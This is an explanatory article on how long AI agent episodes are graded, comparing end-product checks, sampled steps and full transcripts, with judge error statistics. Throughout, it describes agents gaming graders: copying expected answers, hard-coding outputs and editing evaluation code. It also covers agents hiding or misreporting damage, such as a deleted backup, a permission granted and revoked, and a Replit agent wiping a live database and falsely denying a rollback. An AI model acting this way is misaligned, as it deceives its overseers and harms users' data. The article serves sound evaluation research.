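# Grading Long AI Agent Episodes: End Products, Sampled Steps and Full Transcripts

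## What an agent episode leaves behind to grade

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It receives an instruction, takes an action such as running a command or clicking a button, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops or its budget runs out. Agents now write code, operate websites and manage records, and one task may take thousands of actions. Grading an agent means deciding whether it did what the task required. Developers use these grades to compare models, train them and decide which to release.

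Anyone who grades long tasks has to choose how much to examine. Checking only the result is quick, checking selected points along the way takes more effort, and reading the whole record usually takes the most. However careful they are, graders can't find faults that don't show in the parts they examine.

Suppose, as a running example, that a company asks an agent to migrate its customer database to a new system. To reconcile the two systems, the agent must add up the migrated account balances for each region and show that the totals match the old system's. A checking script compares the agent's totals with the expected ones. The agent takes 400 steps. At step 130 it opens the checking script and reads the expected totals. A few steps later it copies them into its reconciliation file, and it never computes the totals itself. At step 260 it deletes a backup folder. The totals match, and the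 agent's final report mentions neither the copying nor the deletion.

The match is not evidence about the migration, because the totals would agree even if the migration had lost half the customers. Step 130 is a *hidden shortcut*, a way to get an acceptable result without doing the work the task was meant to require. Step 260 is *unreported damage*, a harmful side effect that the final report leaves out.

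### Trajectory, transcript and end product

An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the last action. The *end product* is whatever the agent hands over or leaves behind. Here it is the new database, the reconciliation file and the final report. These parts can contradict each other. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the grader needs to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

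The *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that occurred. Write s0 for the state of the environment before the agent acts, a1 for its first action, s1 for the state that results, and so on to the last action aT and the final state sT. The whole trajectory is then

(s0, a1, s1, a2, s2, ..., aT, sT).

In the example, T is 400, a130 is the opening of the script, and a260 is the deletion. The final report counts as part of s400.

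A *transcript* is the stored record of a trajectory, and it may be incomplete or altered. The notation comes from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), where each s is a screenshot. A screenshot shows only part of the machine's state, and a deleted folder may not appear in any screenshot. The transcript may also be missing some of the agent's instructions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider may each supply part of the instructions, so the full text can be hard to reconstruct. Whether opening the checking script at step 130 broke a rule depends partly on what the instructions said about it.

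In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a grader can test the record by replaying it. *AgentMercury* (2026), which describes synthetic business environments for agents, uses this property to rebuild the final state from s0 and the list of actions. In *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents handle non-fungible tokens, which are ownership records on a blockchain. The grader replays every episode from s0 and rejects it if the replay doesn't match the record. A live customer database that other people change all day would be much harder to replay.

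Papers use different terms, which causes some confusion. Anthropic calls an episode a "trial" and treats "transcript" and "trajectory" as synonyms. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines a trajectory as the complete sequence of messages, which is what this section calls a transcript. The two words are worth keeping separate because a judge can read only the transcript.

The *judge* is the script, language model or human expert that gives the verdict. A judge may check whether the episode reached *milestones*, intermediate results defined in advance, such as "all customer tables exist in the new system". Or it may score the episode against a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually with weights. Rosset and colleagues divide the points earned by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. Suppose a rubric for the migration gives 5 points for complete records, 3 for totals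 computed from those records and 2 for leaving other files alone. If the records turn out to be complete, the invented agent earns 5 of 10 points, or 0.5. A score between zero and one is called *partial credit*. A judge that saw only the matching totals and the agent's report would have no reason to withhold any of the 10 points.

### What each method has to go on

The grading methods differ first of all in how much of the trajectory they take as input.

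| Method | Input | Reading the expected totals (step 130) | The deleted backup (step 260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state grading | s400 | No trace | Noticeable only if a check looks for that folder |
| Endpoint grading | s0 and s400 | No trace | Shows as a missing folder, if the comparison covers that disk |
| Milestones | Chosen intermediate results | Noticeable only if a milestone concerns how the totals arose | Noticeable only if a milestone covers the backup |
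| Spot check | A sample of steps | Present if the sample includes step 130 | Present if the sample includes step 260 |
| Full transcript | Every recorded state and action | Present if the log includes file reads | Present if the log includes deletions |

Reading a file changes nothing in the environment, unless the machine keeps an access log and the grader counts that log as part of the state. The states before and after step 130 are therefore identical, and comparing them won't reveal that the agent read the file. The copying a few steps later changes the reconciliation file, but the copied figures are the same ones the agent would have got by honestly summing complete records. Deleting a folder, by contrast, changes the state through to the end of the episode.

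Endpoint grading can also miss a change that the agent later undoes. Wang and colleagues tested trajectories in which an agent gives someone permission to transfer a token and later revokes it. The permissions are the same in the first and last states, and endpoint grading missed 239 of 254 such cases. If the invented agent had restored its backup folder at step 300, the company would have spent forty steps without a backup, and endpoint grading would not have detected it.

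Final-state grading has a limit that better checks cannot remove. Leaving aside the backup folder, a second agent that migrated the same records, computed the totals properly, and wrote the same report would produce the same final state as the first agent. Final-state grading is a function g of the task and the final state sT, so it must give the honest episode and the copied one the same grade. Stricter tests can change that grade but cannot distinguish the two episodes. A language model judge might grade them differently because its answers vary from run to run, but the probability of each grade is the same for both, so any difference is due to chance.

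In practice the problem is wider, because a check seldom reads the whole final state. A script that reads only the totals gives the same grade to every episode with the same totals, whether or not there is a backup folder. A pass-or-fail score also records different kinds of failure identically. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

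A judge with the full trajectory can reproduce any final-state grade by looking only at sT, but nobody can recover the actions from sT alone. Rosset and colleagues therefore call a verifier that inspects only sT, or a fixed subset of the screenshots, a strict approximation of a human judge who has the whole sequence. However, a judge who has all 400 steps can still overlook step 130.

Earlier work on mathematical reasoning also distinguished judging an outcome from judging a process. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), trained language models on grade-school word problems with feedback on either the final number or the steps. The share of wrong final answers was nearly the same, at 23.5% with feedback on the final number and 22.3% with feedback on the steps in one comparison. The reasoning differed far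 more: among problems with a correct final answer, the best model that learned directly from final-answer correctness still made a reasoning error in 12.4% of cases, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), used harder competition-style problems and 800,000 human labels on individual steps to train a model that scored candidate solutions and picked the best. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and beat a scorer trained on final results, whatever the number of candidates. The paper also notes that automatic answer checking misgrades solutions that reach the right number by wrong reasoning, which is the same problem as the copied totals.

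Both papers were about feedback for training in mathematics, and agents differ from that setting in two ways. An agent's wrong action can do outside harm, such as destroying a company's backup, while a wrong line in a mathematical solution does not. Agents' actions are also observable in a way that reasoning is not. *GroundEval* (2026) checks agents without a language-model judge. It follows the spirit of process supervision but grades only externally observable traces, so its verdicts do not depend on whether the agent's written reasoning is honest. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores the completed trajectories of coding agents with a weighted rubric, which can separate episodes that end in the same test result.

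### Measuring how often a judge is wrong

*False acceptance* means passing an episode that should fail, and *false rejection* means failing one that should pass. Passing the invented migration is a false acceptance if the task required real sums and an intact backup. Whether a grade is false depends on what the task required, which has to be settled first and is not always obvious. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a booking task as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy, though Anthropic thought the user got a better solution. On that view the failing grade was a false rejection, but an airline that wanted its policy enforced might well disagree.

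Suppose a judge grades 100 episodes of the migration task, and experts who have studied each one in full know that 80 are good and 20 are bad. These numbers are invented too.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good episodes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Bad episodes | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge accepts 8 of the 20 bad episodes, a false acceptance rate of 40%, and rejects 4 of the 80 good ones, a false rejection rate of 5%. Published figures are hard to interpret without knowing the denominator, because the same 8 false acceptances are only 9.5% of the 84 episodes that passed.

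Plain accuracy here is 88%, because 76 + 12 verdicts are right. That figure overstates how good the judge is, since a script that passed every episode would score 80%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the accuracy on good episodes and the accuracy on bad ones. It is (95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5% for this judge and (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50% for the script, the same as a coin toss.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two judges, corrected for the agreement they would reach by chance. Two judges who each pass 80% of episodes at random will agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* has a worked case with that same figure, in which 68% agreement between two observers is no better than chance. The formula is

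kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. In the table, treat the experts as the second judge. Observed agreement is 0.88. Chance agreement is 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704. Kappa is therefore 0.176 / 0.296, or about 0.59.

Kappa and plain accuracy both change when bad episodes become rarer, even if the judge stays just as good. For example, a judge might miss 40% of bad episodes and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If the number of bad episodes per 1,000 falls from 200 to 20, the judge's accuracy rises from 88% to 94.3% and its kappa falls from 0.59 to 0.27, while its balanced accuracy stays at 77.5%.

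*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing between judges, largely for this reason. In one of its cases, 8.3% of the samples contain violations, and plain accuracy favours a judge that catches 57% of them over one that catches 76%. Balanced accuracy favours the second judge. The paper also shows that an imperfect judge shrinks the measured differences between the models it grades. If 10% of one agent's episodes are bad and 30% of another's, the judge in the table would fail 10.5% of the first agent's episodes and 21.5% of the second's, so a true gap of 20 points would look like 11.

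They reject kappa for this purpose because it measures consistency between two sources of labels, and correcting for chance is pointless when the truth is known. With long agent episodes, what counts as the truth is often just another person's reading of the transcript, and people disagree. Kappa is still useful there. Rosset and colleagues use it to compare their automated judge's agreement with humans to agreement among humans.

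Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, so it doesn't distinguish a judge with 40% false acceptances and 5% false rejections from one with the figures swapped. Both score 77.5%. On the 100 migrations, the judge in the table lets 8 bad episodes through and sends 4 good ones back, while the swapped judge lets 1 bad episode through and sends back 32 good ones. A company that cares about its backups may prefer the swapped judge despite the extra reviewing, so the two error rates are worth reporting separately.

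## Grading the end product

Kirgis and colleagues note that most agent benchmarks grade only the outcome. The grader may be a script that inspects the final state, a set of tests that runs the submitted code, or a professional who compares the work with someone else's. All three sometimes pass bad work and fail good work.

### Scripts that check the final state

To grade with a script, the benchmark's designer fixes the starting state, s0, so that every agent faces the same data, and writes down what the final state should contain. When the agent stops, the script reads certain parts of the final state, compares them with the expected values, and returns a pass or a fail. For the migration, it might count the customer records in the new database, check that every account has an owner, and compare the regional totals with the expected values.

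A designer can store a complete reference state and require the final state to match it exactly. This catches any unrequested change to the compared data, such as deleting a table the task never mentioned, but it also fails an agent that stored phone numbers in a different but valid format. Alternatively, the designer can list properties that the final state must have, such as "no customer is missing". A list accepts different good solutions, but it doesn't check anything the designer forgot to include.

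tau-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, shows how this works for an agent that deals with people. The agent plays an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer (a second language model with its own instructions), looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. Each task comes with a reference set of actions, and grading mostly comes down to whether the agent's final database matches the one those actions would produce. The comparison is quick and gives the same verdict every time, but if the reference actions are wrong, so is the grade.

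### Hidden tests on submitted code

When the end product is code, the grader can run it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks built from real issues in open-source projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix, and it submits a patch (a set of edits). The grader applies the patch to a clean copy and runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests check the new behaviour and fail on the old code, while others passed before the patch and must still pass, to catch patches that break something else.

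The tests have to stay hidden because an agent that can read them can write code that only returns the expected outputs. The migration agent in the invented example did much the same when it opened the checking script.

These tests usually come from the project's own history. Developers wrote them to check one particular fix, often after working it out in a long discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such tests can be too strict for a benchmark, since nobody designed them to accept every correct solution.

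### Experts who compare deliverables

Test suites can't judge the quality of a legal memo or an architectural plan, so some benchmarks use professionals as graders. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation graded the deliverables. Each expert saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with a human professional's. The best model at publication, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

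The blinding was imperfect. The team removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so experts could sometimes have guessed which model produced the work. For example, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues code a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two graders give scores H1 and H2 to the same deliverable, their agreement is

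1 − |H1 − H2|,

averaged over pairs of graders and then over deliverables. One grader's "win" and another's "tie" therefore count as half an agreement. Human experts averaged 70.8% on this measure. An automated grader based on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% with the humans, which sounds close. But two graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would get about 56%, or 50% if they never chose a tie. The automated grader's shortfall of five points is thus a quarter to a third of the humans' whole margin over chance. It also agreed less with the experts on the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output.

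Agreement among automated judges is even weaker evidence, because judges that often agree may share the same blind spots. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which graded GDPval tasks with language models alone, compared three of them and found that any two gave exactly the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time.

A deliverable that loses to a professional's may still be usable, so a win rate of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the work is unfit for use. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second set of experts rate GPT-5's losing entries. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with catastrophic at roughly 3%, and in 23% the new expert preferred the model's version.

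Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, asked graders directly whether an agent's work was acceptable. They assembled 240 freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, that had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and input files. A grader compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's, knowing which is which, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A deliverable scores 1 if the client would not accept it, 2 if it is acceptable and as good as the professional's, and 3 if it is acceptable and better overall. Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. The team also rechecks every AI deliverable that passes, to reduce false acceptances.

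They had tried a detailed rubric for each project but abandoned it because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The graders agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation rate, far above GDPval's figure, probably mostly because the agents rarely succeeded. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each passed 2.5% at random would agree 95.1% of the time. Individual graders may have passed somewhat more projects than the majority verdicts did, which would slightly lower the chance figure. The 94.4% is still very weak evidence that graders can recognise acceptable work. When graders compared two AI deliverables and could answer "first", "second" or "equal", they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and directly contradicted each other in only 5.9% of cases.

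Scores have risen quickly since. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise comes from more generous test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a budget of $30 per project for the original runs, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. At a pass rate around 41%, two graders would agree by chance only a little over half the time, so a new agreement figure would be much more informative than the old one.

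Whether an end product is acceptable also depends on who judges it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders. It built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in real applications, and tuned the judge's threshold until it matched the human pass rate of 3.3% on earlier models. On newer models, the judge's pass rates were two to three times too high. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where humans passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where humans passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could be good enough for comparing models.

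In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply photorealistic renders. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Both files were in the deliverable, so a judge with some skill in the software could open the 3D model and see that the render was fake, without needing the transcript.

### What maintainers made of code that passed the tests

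Tests and expert reviews of the same work may give different results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers (the developers who decide which changes enter a project) to review 296 AI-written code changes from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

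The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or asked for revisions, giving their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the change. It removed leftover debugging files from the agents' work and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favored the agents.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR checked how strict they were with good code by mixing in 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the realistic maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

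On that adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' changes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the changes, or 34% after the adjustment. METR reports that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for noise in the reviews.

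The 68% is itself uncertain, since it rests on only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and this uncertainty alone would put the gap anywhere from roughly 16 to 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

What the gap means depends on why the maintainers rejected the changes. Some changes didn't fix the issue, had bugs or broke other code, so passing them was a false acceptance. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and passing those was a false acceptance only if the task required code that the project would take. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't work properly. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the gain was mostly in changes whose only fault was poor code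 quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on that quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code by this standard than Anthropic's models.

To check whether the maintainers were just being picky, METR counted a change as a success if its reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the results were almost the same.

METR is careful not to generalise too far from this result, which comes from one benchmark and one agent set-up. The maintainers lacked the automated checks that a live project runs on each change, and they may have recognised some of the human-written code because it was already in their projects. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would get comments and revise, so METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also now more than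 a year old. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for that trend is weak, and the trend mostly disappears when only the leading model of each period is counted. METR also assumed that any change which failed the tests would have failed review too. In a small, non-random check of 27 tasks, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in one.

Finding this gap didn't require transcripts. The maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests graded, but considered more of what was in them. The result therefore doesn't really belong in Kirgis and colleagues' table of problems identified through log analysis. Someone worried that benchmark scores overstate how useful agents are should probably inspect the end product more closely before inspecting the whole episode.

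### Good work that graders fail

Errors in the other direction can be just as large. Kirgis and colleagues re-examined tau-Bench Airline using results from 13 models. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse, since either pattern suggests that the task is flawed. They then gave language-model judges the instructions, the transcript, the agent's submission and the reference answer, but not the original grade, and asked whether the submission should have counted as correct. They then checked each task by hand.

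They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference actions conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, so an agent that obeyed it would fail. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous and the conversation could go in a direction the designers hadn't planned. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

The score is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts. Its average over the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the faulty tasks were removed. Since the sound tasks make up half the benchmark, they account for 20.0 of the original 20.8 points. The remaining 0.8 points imply that agents solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts.

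However, part of the doubling comes from the method. The search started from tasks nobody had solved, so it mostly found faults in those tasks, and removing them had to raise the average. It was also unlikely to find tasks where bad work passes. Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks without repairing them, so we don't know how the agents would have done on corrected versions. The hand-checked faults are real, but the 40.0% score covers only half of the benchmark, and that half looks easier.

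The transcripts were useful here because they showed where agents and graders disagreed. But the faults were in the policies, instructions and reference answers, and a patient designer could have found many of them before running any agents.

OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

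Many of the faults cause false rejections. Some tests require implementation details that aren't in the instructions. Some instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, or point towards the wrong behaviour. In the migration, a script that checked for a region called "North-West" would fail an honest agent that wrote "Northwest". OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers picked this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review did so for only 4.1%.

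A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. The leading score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes. Others may be lucky guesses at unstated requirements, or solutions the model had seen in training, a problem OpenAI had already found in SWE-bench Verified. The 30% estimate of broken tasks may also be too low, because the 445 tasks the first filter didn't flag never got the deeper review.

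Smaller grading errors can matter too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict numerical tolerances understated Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

Loosening a check will let some of this work pass, but it may also let more bad work through. Better instructions avoid that risk, because an agent that knows the required region names can use them.

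### When the end product is enough

Formal mathematics is probably the clearest case where grading the end product is enough. Anthropic says its latest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means writing it in a language that lets a computer check each step. Someone still has to confirm that the file states the right theorem and adds no extra assumptions. After that, the grader doesn't need to know how the models arrived at the proof, because every step that matters is in the file.

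For most work, grading the end product is enough only under certain conditions. The task's requirements must concern the result, and the judge must examine every part of the result that they cover. The expected answer must be correct, leave room for other good answers, and be inaccessible to the agent. Finally, the agent must have had no chance to do lasting harm outside the part that the judge inspects. A benchmark can meet this last condition by running the agent in a disposable copy of the environment, but a company that gives an agent access to its live systems usually can't.

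How accurate a grade needs to be also depends on its purpose. A judge that scores every model too high may still rank them correctly, as the Center for AI Safety's did, but a company deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work needs that work's grade to be right.

The migration meets few of these conditions. The agent could read the expected totals and delete folders that the script never checked. The script in the example passes the episode. A better check would compare the new database, record by record, with an export of the old one that the agent couldn't touch. If half the customers were missing, the agent would fail regardless of the totals. If all the records had arrived, the migration itself was sound, and a company that only wanted its data moved might reasonably be satisfied with that part. A reviewer who knew about the backup folder would find it missing and fail the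 episode. The reconciliation file would still pass, even though the agent copied the figures in it.

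## Shortcuts and damage that a correct end product hides

The copied reconciliation file passes because the file itself is correct. Real agents have produced similar cases for several reasons, and the reason determines where a grader would have to look. The agent may have found the answer instead of working it out, or satisfied the grader without doing the work. It may have broken a rule and then reversed what it did, damaged something that the grader doesn't check, or told the user something untrue. It may also have succeeded by luck.

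### Answers looked up or copied

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs and compared what they saw with reports from evaluators such as METR. In several of their cases, the agent came across the answer. Agents that were supposed to research factual questions online found the benchmark's dataset on a public website, noted that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. In a set of cybersecurity exercises that required agents to obtain secret strings by hacking, some took the strings from write-ups posted online. Agents fixing bugs for SWE-bench looked in the project's version history, where they could see a later version of the code.

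As with the copied totals, checking the answer can't reveal the shortcut, but a record of the pages and files the agent opened could. Kirgis and colleagues accept that finding the answer takes some skill, possibly an important one. But it isn't the skill the designers wanted to measure, and anyone who reads the score as evidence of hacking or debugging ability will overestimate the agent.

Designers can close each of these routes once they know about it, for example by blocking the web or deleting the version history, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every route. A grader who sees only the final answer also can't tell when an agent looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. METR saw OpenAI's model o3 search unsuccessfully for a solution that had leaked into a task's metadata.

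### Graders satisfied without the work

Other agents in the same catalogue exploited the grading. Some wrote programs that returned hard-coded solutions instead of computing them. Some used bugs in the scoring function, and some edited the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of how they performed. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's scripts, but it worked from text files and never ran the scripts.

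These cases are often easier to catch than looked-up answers, because the evidence is in the end product. Anyone who reads a hard-coded program can see what it does, and it will usually fail on a new test input. A grader who keeps an untouched copy of the evaluation code can run that instead of the agent's version. The reproduced figure is harder to catch, because a correct figure looks the same whether or not the agent ran anything.

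### Violations undone before the end

In one episode of NFTBench, the blockchain benchmark, a user asked the agent to authorise a payment of exactly the listed price, buy a token and send it to a third person. If any part was impossible, the agent was to do none of it. The price was 6,000 units and the account held 5,000, and the agent had read both figures before it acted. It authorised the payment anyway, and the purchase failed. It then withdrew the authorisation, granted it again and withdrew it again, which returned the permissions to their original state. Finally, it declared the task infeasible and stated that it had carried out none of the transaction.

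Wang and colleagues measured how often graders miss such shortcuts and damage. Each of their tasks has goals for the final state and constraints that the agent must respect, many of them throughout the episode. Their full grader replays the episode and checks every step with fixed rules, without a language model. They compared it with two simpler methods. Final-state grading checks the goals, the constraints that apply to the last state, and whether the agent was right to finish, refuse or ask a question. Endpoint grading also compares the last state with the first.

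Each of fifteen models attempted 213 tasks once, for a total of 3,195 episodes. Final-state grading passed 63 episodes that the full grader failed, and 43 of those contained forbidden permissions. Wang and colleagues could run endpoint grading on all but 11 episodes, and it still passed 23 that the full grader failed. In 16 of these, the agent had carried out only part of an all-or-nothing request. The other seven involved forbidden permissions or changes to someone's existing rights. Neither simpler method failed an episode that the full grader passed.

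The effect on the benchmark's results was small. Final-state grading raised a model's score by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and swapped two pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Endpoint grading raised scores by at most 0.017 and did not change the ranking.

Endpoint grading missed few episodes mainly because few agents broke rules in ways it can't detect. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues planted faults, and endpoint grading missed 239 of the 254 in which a permission was granted and then revoked. The full grader caught all 1,357 planted faults and passed all 366 harmless variations on the correct solutions.

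That perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the full grader is also the reference standard. The 63 and the 23 are episodes on which a simpler method disagreed with the full grader's rules, so they can't reveal mistakes in those rules. The planted faults also broke the kinds of constraints that those rules cover. If the designers forgot a constraint, all three methods would pass an episode that violated it.

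Even fixed rules depend on how someone reads the instructions. Two tasks required the agent to revoke certain permissions and to "leave the collection's transfers locked". The reference solution unlocks the collection, revokes the permissions and locks the collection again. One human reviewer rejected the label on both tasks, but a benchmark author decided that "leave" referred only to the final state and kept the labels. If the transfers had to stay locked throughout, the reference solution itself breaks the instruction before restoring the lock.

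### Damage outside the checked state

Lasting damage is easier to find if the grader checks the part of the environment where it occurred. Wang and colleagues also planted 285 transfers in which the agent sent away an asset it had no task-related reason to move. Final-state grading caught six of them. Endpoint grading caught all 285 because it compares the holdings of every account in the test, including accounts the task never mentions. It also caught about 40 of the 63 episodes that final-state grading had wrongly passed.

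A simulated blockchain makes such a comparison easy because its whole state is on record. A company's systems are rarely recorded so completely, and an agent may have access to more of them than anyone thinks to check. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and after Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

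The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, which delayed the recovery. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

People soon noticed this damage because a missing production database is hard to overlook, but a grader who only tested the software under development would have missed it. A grader who inspected the production database would have seen the deletion, but would have had to try the rollback to discover that the agent was wrong about it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Those measures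 probably do more good than better grading would, since grading happens after the data is gone.

### False statements to the user

Customer service agents can misinform people and still leave the database correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for this in tau-Bench's airline and retail tasks. They had GPT-5 read each conversation and the company policy, then judge whether the agent followed the policy in its actions, described the policy correctly, reported the data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They call an episode a "corrupt success" if it passed the benchmark but failed any of these six checks.

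About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt by this standard, as were 78% of Mistral-Large-3's airline successes. Mistral-Large-3 made up flight details and miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 tended to promise an action once the customer had confirmed it and then never make the tool call. Those episodes passed, so the benchmark's check can't have required the promised action, but a real customer would still have been waiting for it.

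Counting only clean successes also changes which model looks better. In retail, Mistral's model passed 68% of episodes and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking passed 61%. Without the corrupt successes, Mistral's model falls to 16% and Kimi to 27%.

Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of each model's. This is good evidence that the flagged cases are real, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, and it had the lowest rate of corrupt successes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is also limited because it treats all violations as equally serious. An agent that misdescribes a fee the customer doesn't have to pay fails just as completely as one that takes an action the policy forbids.

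### Rules broken on the way to a perfect score

Some violations never change the state, so the agent has nothing to undo. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool for finding such violations. A language model turns the agent's instructions into a list of rules and predicts the steps the task should take. Other language-model calls then compare the transcript with both. In one airline task the list had 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps. The transcripts came from tau2-bench, a successor to tau-Bench that adds telecom customer service.

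Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in 58 episodes but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). Most of the breaches AgentPex found were formal. The instructions prohibited the agent from writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and Claude did so 449 times, accounting for 62% of its 723 breaches. Those two counts cover all 140 of its episodes, including the failures, so they don't show in how many of the 48 Claude broke only this rule.

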